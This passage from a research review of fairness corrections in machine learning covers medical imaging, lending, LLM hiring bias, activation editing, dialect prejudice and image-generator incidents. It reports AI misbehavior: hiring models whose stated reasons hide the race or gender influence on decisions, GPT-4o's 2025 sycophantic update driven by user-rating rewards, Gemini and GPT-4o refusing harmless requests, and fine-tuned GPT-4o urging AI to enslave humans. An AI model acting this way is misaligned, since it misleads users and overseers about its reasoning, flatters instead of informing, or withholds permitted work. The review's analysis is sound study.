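The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed well overall in Boston also tended to do so elsewhere, but fairness was far less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in the two settings ranged from 0.98, for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, to −0.50, for detecting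 collapsed lungs with patients grouped by both sex and race.

Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. If L₁ and L₂ are the error rates of two groups, then

gap elsewhere = gap at home + (change in L₁) − (change in L₂).

Correcting a gap in the original population reduces only the first term on the right. For example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly cleared sick women and sick men there at almost the same rate. In Boston, its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points. Nobody could have predicted the Boston gap from the one at Stanford.

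Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a better way to choose a model when a developer has only the original data. They excluded models whose overall performance was well below the best, then compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and grouping. Choosing models whose internal representations revealed the least about a patient's group led to smaller average fairness gaps on external data than choosing models with the smallest gap on the original data. They measured this by freezing each model's representation and training a simple classifier to predict the group from it. Among the training methods, one that penalized models for encoding the group also produced the smallest average gap on external data.

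This result is useful because the rule needs no data from the new hospital. But the result is an average, so it may not hold at a particular hospital. The reported p-values, as small as 10⁻⁹⁴, also make the result look more certain than 42 overlapping comparisons can justify. They seem to come from comparing a thousand resampled averages.

Other researchers doubt that hiding the group is a good goal in itself. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) points out that a representation that contains only signs of disease can still reveal a patient's group if the disease is more common in that group. Making the group unrecognizable would then remove medical information. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias. Yang and colleagues make a similar exception for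 diseases that depend directly on a demographic trait, as breast cancer does on sex. Their rule is easier to defend as a way to choose among models that already perform well than as a reason to erase all trace of a patient's group.

### Cut-offs tested in eight domains

A correction may fail even on new people from the same population. Narla set separate cut-offs within each of eight domains and tested them in the same domain. Some still narrowed the gap in approval rates on the training records but widened it on the test records.

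The worst cases involved random forests, a type of model that can fit its training records almost perfectly. Its scores for those records are much more confident than its scores for new people, so cut-offs based on the training scores don't suit anyone else. On a small set of student records, the gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla set the cut-offs on records that weren't used to train the model, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

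The three nearly fair models that got worse had a different problem. Two of them were for loans to agricultural businesses. One of these predicted that about 2% of businesses would default, with a gap of 0.9 percentage points between types of business. With the new cut-offs, it predicted default for 16% to 19% of each type, although only 5% defaulted, and the gap grew to 3.1 points. The model had been nearly fair partly because it flagged almost no businesses, which left little room for a gap.

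The third case, in consumer lending, got worse by only 0.1 points, so the warning about nearly fair models is based mostly on one data set. The rise in predicted defaults is also not entirely due to the fairness constraint, because Narla's procedure gave equal importance to recognizing defaulters and repayers, while the original models used a standard cut-off. Still, a developer can easily check for this problem by comparing the rates in each group before and after a correction, as well as the gap between them.

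### Populations that change over time

The population a model is used on can change over time, even if the model stays in the same place. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on operations performed at American veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict deaths, readmissions and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tracked the models' performance every quarter until 2023, using records of about 1.7 million operations in all. Over that time, the share of operations on women rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

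The gaps between Black and white patients and between women and men changed over the years, even in models the researchers kept up to date. A monitoring program triggered an update whenever a model's probabilities became less accurate for patients as a whole, which happened two to six times per model. Some updates restored fairness, while others widened the gaps. Each update applied the same adjustment to everyone, so it couldn't target an error that affected one group.

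Developers can monitor the gaps directly. Narla tested an alarm that adds up the amount by which the gap in approval rates exceeds 11 points at each reading, and sounds when the total passes 10. It worked as expected, but only on simulated shifts whose size Narla had chosen. The choice of measure also matters. After the employer closed, the lender's approval gap of 12.5 points would set off this alarm at the seventh reading, although its true positive rates were still equal.

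To test whether an update has helped, Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, recommend running the updated model and the original on the same new records, and deciding beforehand how large a difference would count. They also ask developers to report performance separately for each group, since a smaller gap may only mean that the model now performs worse for the better-served group.

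### What each layer needs in order to adapt

Cut-offs are the easiest correction to adapt. A lender can restore demographic parity using only the scores and group membership of its new applicants, because it can count its own approvals. To restore equal true positive rates, it also needs to know who repaid. It can leave the cut-offs for equal true positive rates unchanged if it has good reason to believe that repayers' scores in each group are distributed as before. A small group may provide too few records to set a cut-off reliably. Corrections to finished decisions also held up best in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's tests, where privacy noise had distorted the training data.

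Updating a correction to the data for a new population requires new outcomes and retraining. Reweighing, for instance, gives each of B's repayers a weight of 1.17 in the lender's original records. After the employer closes, the right weight is 1.62, and the old weights would leave group and repayment linked. The lender can't calculate the new weight until it knows how many people repay. Adding records from elsewhere is risky because the shift they introduce can outweigh the benefit of a larger sample, as Tan and colleagues found in intensive care.

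Changing the objective also means retraining, and a penalty measures the gap only in the population that supplies the training data. Some methods try to prepare a model for a population it hasn't seen. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists 26 methods for keeping models fair under various shifts, most of which act during training. Of the 11 designed for covariate shift alone, 9 need no data from the new population, but 11 of the other 15 need such data. Methods that don't use it rely on assumptions about the shift. One approach uses only features that satisfy the conditions for a fairness gap to carry over to the new population. Schrouff and colleagues found that no features would qualify in their intensive-care example, which would leave the model with nothing to base its predictions on.

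Retraining for each site avoids some of these assumptions, but a company with hundreds of hospital customers would then have to maintain and check hundreds of models, each with its own small set of local records. Keeping one model and setting cut-offs locally takes much less work, provided the scores are still informative at every site.

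## Whether an instruction holds in a new context

An operator can't recalculate a written instruction to a language model the way a lender can recalculate its cut-offs for new applicants. The instruction stays the same while the text around it changes, for instance when the operator adds a description of the employer or asks for a different form of answer. The model may then stop following the instruction, or follow it in cases the operator didn't have in mind.

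### Hiring instructions that passed a simple test

Tamkin and colleagues' instructions against discrimination worked on one-paragraph descriptions of people. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions still work when a model screens job applicants in conditions closer to a real company's.

The study gave a model 111 real information technology résumés, each under different names and pronouns, so that the same résumé seemed to belong to a Black or white woman or man. The model had to decide whether to offer an interview. The study measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates, in percentage points.

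Every test included one of four instructions against bias, which Karvonen and Marks wrote or borrowed. They tried each separately and averaged the results. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. The one from Tamkin and colleagues also ruled out discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups. Another told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest explained over several paragraphs why favoring any group is unfair.

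When the prompt contained little more than the résumé and the instruction, the models treated the groups almost equally. The gaps in four open models were about 2 points or less. The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from the careers pages of companies such as Meta and General Motors. In some tests they also told the model that the job was highly competitive and that it should accept only candidates in roughly the "top 10%".

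The gaps came back even though the instructions hadn't changed. With Meta's description in the prompt, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Averaged across the four instructions, the largest gap in the study was 12 points, and gaps under individual instructions reached 15. The gaps always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

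It was hard to predict which details would matter. When Karvonen and Marks asked the three commercial models to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when they added the "top 10%" rule, though for that test they had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted passages in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favor some groups.

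The simple test may have been easy partly because the models accepted almost everyone, which left little room to treat groups differently. Gemma 2 27B offered interviews to 95% of candidates in the simple test and 80% in the realistic one, while Mistral's rate fell from 87% to 40%. Every condition included an instruction, so the results show that the instructions weren't enough in the realistic test, but not that they had no effect there. Neither point helps employers much, because they reject most applicants and need the instruction to work when they do.

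### Explanations that never mentioned race or gender

An employer might not catch this kind of bias by reading the model's reasons. In settings where the decisions were clearly biased, Karvonen and Marks found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them.

They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write out longer reasoning, a process Anthropic trained with reinforcement learning. In one setting, it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and again its reasoning never mentioned either. One résumé described a military IT specialist with about 20 years of experience. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the candidate's skills would transfer from government work and recommended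 an interview, but under the name Todd Baker, it rejected the candidate, citing the government background and an outdated résumé format.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used the same résumés to test seven models with an automated method. A language model suggested features that might affect a decision, the software added or removed each feature, and another model checked whether the tested model's explanations cited it. The researchers counted an influence as unstated if the explanations cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Five of the seven models had an unstated preference for women, and five had one for Black candidates, mostly of 3 to 5 points.

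The models generally did not mention race, but Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A model that does mention race may still be influenced by it.

### Moving the model's internal state to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal state so that race and gender would have less influence on its decisions. As a model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in that space, so activations for texts about women tend to lie further along a certain direction than those for texts about men.

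The method, affine concept editing, has four steps, which the researchers carried out for each attribute at each network layer.

First, they ran the model on texts that differed in the attribute and averaged the activations for each group to get r₊ and r₋.

Next, they found the direction that separates the groups:

d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε), u = d / ‖d‖.

The subtraction gives the difference between the averages. σ is the standard deviation of each number in the activations, and dividing by it keeps numbers that vary widely for other reasons from dominating. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the second formula scales the result to length 1.

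They then calculated how far along this direction each group's average lies, and took the midpoint:

b = ½ (⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩).

Finally, whenever the model was in use, they moved every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u,

where the sum covers race and gender, each with its own u and b.

Suppose the average for white candidates lies at 5 along the race direction and the average for Black candidates at 1. The midpoint is 3. The edit moves an activation at 4.2 back by 1.2 and one at 0.5 forward by 2.5, so both end up at 3. Everything at right angles to the direction stays as it was. (With two attributes, the result is exact only if their directions are at right angles to each other.)

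SentDebias, the method that Steed and colleagues tested, can instead set an activation's component along the direction to 0. In this example, 0 is not between the two groups' averages, so the component might take a value that the model seldom produces. Karvonen and Marks found that the Gemma 3 models stopped giving valid answers when the component was set to 0, and that moving it to the midpoint did less damage.

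### What the edit achieved and what it cost

The researchers found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés with company descriptions, so the edit had to work on material unlike the texts it came from. The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in all four open models, and usually below 1. It also worked when they combined General Motors' description with the "top 10%" rule.

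A harder test used résumés without names. The researchers added a line saying that the candidate belonged to an alumni technology network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and in the same two cities. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this gap too, even though its race direction was learned from names. A college's name can also suggest prestige or region. The researchers argue that a race direction learned from separate data wouldn't have narrowed the gap if race had played no part in it. This is plausible, though people's names can also hint at social class.

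The table shows the edit's effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and on the share of all candidates who got an interview in the realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
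| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss in general ability was negligible for two of the models and noticeable for the smaller Gemma 3. Interview rates changed by at most 1.8 percentage points in the simple test, but in the realistic one Gemma 3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group to the higher group's rate would lift the average by only 6 points, so the edit also seems to have made this model more lenient. An employer who used the edit would have to check how selective the model was afterward.

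The edit requires access to a model's internal state, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on open models, although they had shown instructions failing in commercial ones too. They treated race as Black or white and gender as male or female, and they didn't test age or disability. A single direction can't capture differences among several racial groups. Their prompts also didn't include the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would supply.

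### An earlier edit that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a similar idea in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on short invented profiles of college and job applicants. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names.

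Instructions not to discriminate made the models worse at screening applicants. The researchers scored bias from 0, when applicants with the same qualifications always get the same answer, to 50. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3, and telling it that ignoring race was "very important" made it reject every job applicant. With most of the instructions, Llama accepted nearly everyone, which brought its bias score close to 0 but made it useless for screening.

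Nguyen and Tan then trained a search procedure to find the part of Gemma's internal state that carried race. It found 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at one layer, and they replaced that part with its average across applicants. The bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. Replacing the part found using admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when admissions profiles were written as bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, the edit cut the share of applicants admitted from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the edit did no better than a crude control that averaged the whole activation. The results for Llama were weaker still.

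Karvonen and Marks chose their test partly because of these results. Their models were several times larger, and they edited a single direction per attribute at every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan replaced hundreds of dimensions at one point. Any of these differences could explain why one edit transferred and the other didn't, and neither study isolates their effects. Someone who adopts an activation edit still has to test it on each new prompt format, just as they would an instruction.

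### Newer models and other countries

Most of these models are old, and several studies from 2026 have tested newer ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of candidates who differed only in name, for about 6,000 real American job postings. They based the test on a field experiment in which large American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 1.6 points more often than those with Black-sounding names. The table shows the gaps for five of the models. A positive number means the model favored white or male candidates.

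| Model | White minus Black, in points | Male minus female, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favored white candidates. The models released since then either favored Black candidates, by up to 3 points, or showed no significant racial gap. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

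That is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues used a single short prompt, which included the employer, job and location but no details about the company's culture and no instruction against bias. The models Karvonen and Marks tested had also looked fair until they made the prompt more realistic. The panel ends with models from April 2026, so it doesn't cover the stronger ones released since.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested an instruction on a fairly recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female Japanese names. They then asked the models, entirely in Japanese, to score the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs such as doctor, nurse and finance manager. Women scored 0.16 points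 higher on average, a small difference that could still decide between closely matched candidates.

The researchers then told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name. The gap shrank only to 0.14 points. This change wasn't statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a reduction of about two-fifths to a slight increase. Llama showed a significant gap only with the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might have worked better.

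Finding a wording that works everywhere may not be realistic, because language models are sensitive to wording in all kinds of tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared ways of training models with up to 8 billion weights to perform equally well however a task was phrased. With the best method they tested, performance still differed by at least 40% between the best and worst phrasings.

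Instructions can also work on one question and fail on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. Most favored hiring women over men with the same résumé, but most also recommended paying women less. An instruction to evaluate everyone fairly and uphold diversity, equity and inclusion didn't consistently reduce either bias. An employer who checked only the hiring decisions would have missed the gap in pay.

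Attributes other than race and gender also matter. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, a 2026 study of 29 models and 177 occupations, found that models favored female and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones.

### When the employer removes the names

If a model can't be made to ignore names, an employer can remove them. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced every name with a neutral marker, the gender gap almost vanished. It was almost bound to, because the male and female versions of each prompt differed only in the name. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés with the marker, apparently because it triggered the model's safety training.

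Real résumés contain other clues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on anonymous résumés written for real jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each of 100 résumés, keeping the work history the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a man or woman of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian background. The models could identify ethnicity and gender from these details almost perfectly, with languages revealing ethnicity and hobbies and activities revealing gender.

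The researchers had the models either choose between a marked résumé and the plain original or score each résumé separately. In both tests, the models favored résumés that suggested Chinese and Caucasian candidates over those that suggested Malay and Indian ones. The top and bottom groups differed by 6 to 7 points on average. When the models scored résumés separately, they also ranked men above women in all four ethnic groups. Asking for a short explanation didn't reliably reduce the differences.

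A robotics club may signal technical interest as well as gender, so some of these differences could reflect the activities themselves. But when the résumés differed only in the languages listed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested this way, although no job required a particular language. The résumés also used deliberately strong stereotypes, so the gaps measure how easily such clues can influence a model, not how much discrimination happens in practice.

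Anyone designing a correction needs to know the direction of these gaps, which varies by test and by model. The American and Japanese tests mostly found a preference for women, while the Singapore scoring test found one for men. An employer who added points to men's scores to correct the first gap would widen the second. In Nguyen and Tan's tests, Gemma 2B favored white applicants while most larger models favored Black ones. An instruction to ignore demographic details doesn't require choosing a direction, but it works only if the model follows it.

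Equal decisions in one test may also hide a difference that matters elsewhere. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) identified a direction in three small open models that tracked how expert a person seemed. Details such as race and gender could shift a model's position along this direction even when its answers didn't noticeably change. Pushing Gemma 2 9B toward the "novice" end cut its hiring rate from 78% to 53%. This makes it plausible that a new context could turn a hidden difference into unequal decisions, though the researchers changed the hiring rate by editing the model, not the context.

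### Gemini's historical figures

Google had the opposite problem in February 2024. About three weeks after its Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people, users started sharing historical scenes with an implausible mix of races. Gizmodo (2024) described Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with apparent refusals to show white people. Google paused the feature, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

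Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, published an explanation the next day, titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had wanted the tool to work for users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as historical scenes and requests that specified a person's race ("a white veterinarian with a dog"). Raghavan also wrote that the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

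It isn't clear which layer the correction was in. Gemini's image feature ran on Imagen 2, a separate image model, and Raghavan attributed the fault to how the feature was tuned. "Tuning" usually means further training, which would put the correction in the data or the objective. But people also use the word loosely for adjusting instructions, and Raghavan gave no details.

Instructions are a real possibility, because OpenAI had used them for a similar purpose. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, recounts how a researcher in December 2023 extracted GPT-4's instructions for describing images. The instructions required the model to specify people's ancestry and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". A rule like that works at the inference layer and has no exception for Vikings unless someone writes one. Google's emergency measure also worked at the inference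 layer, since Google could switch off pictures of people without retraining.

### Too weak in one case, too broad in another

In the hiring tests, the instruction plainly covered the decision the model was making, but the model didn't fully follow it. Gemini's correction took effect but failed because it also applied to requests where the user or the historical setting had already determined who should appear.

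These faults call for different tests. To find an instruction that a model ignores, a developer has to repeat the intended task with longer prompts and stricter rules. To find one that the model applies too widely, the developer has to collect cases where the right response is to change nothing. Gemini would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of football players and dog walkers, because that test would have included no such cases.

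Stronger wording may help with an instruction that the model ignores, but it can also make the model apply the instruction too widely or stop doing its job, as Gemma 2B did when it rejected everyone. Adding exceptions can narrow a correction that is too broad, but nobody can list them all in advance. A model that had learned why Google wanted variety might recognize the exceptions itself. Li and colleagues' experiments with documents that explain a rule's purpose suggest that this can help, but the experiments didn't cover images or hiring.

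Gao and colleagues suspect that the hiring gaps arose because companies trained newer models to avoid the older preference for white and male candidates and overcorrected. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* also points to this later training as a cause. If they are right, an employer's instruction fails because it is too weak to overcome the effects of that training. The theory fits the change in the direction of the gaps after 2023, but Gao and colleagues compared finished models from different companies, which differ in much more than this training.

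Activation edits can also apply where they shouldn't. Karvonen and Marks's edit moves every activation to the midpoint, even when the question is about the civil rights movement and race is part of the subject. An employer can avoid this by turning the edit on only while the model screens résumés. Google couldn't separate the uses as easily, because the same image tool had to handle requests for both football players and Vikings.

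## What else a correction teaches or removes

Gemini's correction for variety failed because it also affected requests it wasn't meant for. A correction at any layer can also change a different kind of behavior, one that its designers never thought to test.

### A filter that removed women

In 2022, OpenAI tried to keep its image generator, DALL·E 2, from producing violent or sexual pictures by removing such pictures from the training data, which held hundreds of millions of captioned images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained classifiers to recognize violent or sexual images and set the cut-offs to miss as few as possible, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, although most of the removed images broke no rule.

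To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell by only about 9%. That seems small next to the change in the pictures of CEOs, but the shift within one subject can be much larger than the average over all captions. To explain the difference between the two words, OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System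 Card* gives the same two reasons for the next model.

The repair was a form of reweighing. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and gave each remaining image the weight

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

Suppose half the original pictures show dogs and half show cats, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. Dogs now make up a third of the data. The formula gives each dog picture a weight of 1.5 and each cat picture 0.75, which restores the even split.

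OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would pick up broad categories, such as pictures of women, that had become rarer after filtering. A classifier that could tell exactly which images the filter rejects would give every surviving image the same weight, so the weighting would have no effect.

After more training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had seen the problem. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. The weighting was only meant to undo the changes filtering had caused, so it left the original bias toward male CEOs in place.

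OpenAI also removed near-duplicate images from the same data because the model sometimes copied pictures it had seen many times. This eliminated almost a quarter of the data, including useful variations such as the same clock showing different times. The company worried that quality would suffer, but human judges slightly preferred pictures from the model trained on the remaining data.

### Less open racism, the same dialect prejudice

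In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues studied a prejudice that the judges in preference training could easily miss. They adapted a sociolinguistic technique in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each text t into a prompt such as "a person who says t tends to be" and recorded

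P(x | prompt containing t; θ),

the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a word x, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. Since the two texts in a pair mean the same thing, any difference in the probabilities comes from the dialect. The researchers also ran the test on unpaired tweets, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things too, and got similar results.

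The tests covered 12 models, from GPT2 to GPT4. When the only evidence in an invented trial was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the defendant was described as guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Further tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text showed that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't account for the results.

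Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT3 with its successor GPT3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, to see what preference training does. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans when asked about them openly, and the five it associated most strongly with African American English when race was not mentioned.

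| | GPT3 | GPT3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Given text in African American English | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the open associations became significantly more favorable, reaching 1.05. The associations with the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change well within what chance could produce.

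The researchers' explanation is that people generally recognize open racism but rarely prejudice about dialect. Developers filter open racism out of training text, and judges mark it down. But common data sets for preference training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally, so nothing in training discourages the prejudice.

Hofmann and colleagues write that preference training "exacerbates" the gap between what models state openly and what they associate with the dialect. Their figures show that the gap grew because the open statements improved, not because the hidden prejudice got worse. This can mislead anyone who tests only the open statements into concluding that the problem is solved. Because GPT3 and GPT3.5 are finished commercial models, differences other than preference training may also have contributed.

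### Steering a model toward the user's dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) looked at a related fault in six open models with 14 billion to 70 billion weights. The researchers collected 17,479 tweets in African American English, translated them into standard English, and split each into a beginning and a continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The models also labeled the sentiment of the two versions differently in 15% to 53% of pairs.

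The main remedy was activation steering. The researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations across 7,000 pairs of texts to get a direction from standard English to African American English. To find where to apply it, they scrambled the model's input at the dialect words, restored the activations at one place at a time, and measured how far each restoration moved the model toward the matching continuation. They then added the direction while the model was in use, at the four layers where restoration had moved it furthest.

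The published results compare steering with fine-tuning a small set of added weights on continuations in the right dialect, and with context-aware decoding, which gives the preceding text more influence over each next token. The table averages these results over the six models.

| Method | Chose African American English after African American English | Chose standard English after standard English |
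|---|---|---|
| No correction | 38% | 84% |
| Context-aware decoding | 43% | 84% |
| Fine-tuning | 48% | 83% |
| Steering | 60% | 83% |

Prompts, with or without worked examples, did worse than steering on every measure of bias. This reverses the result for written characters, where training was on average more robust than steering, so neither training nor steering is better for every kind of behavior.

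Steering affected more than the choice of continuation. In all six models, sentiment labels for the two versions of a tweet agreed more often, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Scores on general knowledge and math changed by at most 2.5 points. But Phi-3 got noticeably worse at predicting standard English. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 19%, compared with less than 5% in the other five models.

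Three native speakers on the research team compared continuations without knowing which came from a steered model. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73% of comparisons and the unsteered one a better match in 10%. They also judged the steered text to be exaggerated far less often. The study didn't test whether steering changes the judgments about crime and employment that Hofmann and colleagues measured. It cites earlier work in which Black users wanted to choose when a chatbot used their dialect, a choice they would lose if an operator turned steering on for everyone.

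### A new reward for ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thought had gone wrong.

OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal was reasonable to try. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI first explained, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on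 short-term feedback".

The update included other changes, such as better use of fresh data and of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. Each change had looked good alone. A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. Two separate changes each move 20% of the total weight from the main signal to signals that behave like the ratings.

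| Changes made | Score of the honest answer | Score of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Either one | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training still favors honesty with either change alone but favors flattery with both. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would approve each of them.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the fault. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

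OpenAI first intervened at the inference layer, changing the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then turned to longer-term work, including adding sycophancy tests to its release process and treating personality problems as grounds for delaying a launch.

The order makes sense because a prompt is quick to change and the old model was already available. Restoring the old model also undid whatever the update had improved. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one reward signal at a time, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

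### Insecure code and general malice

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior far outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

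On questions that had nothing to do with code, it also sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or offered harmful advice. On a set of eight open questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. This is the emergent misalignment that Tice and colleagues' added documents did not prevent.

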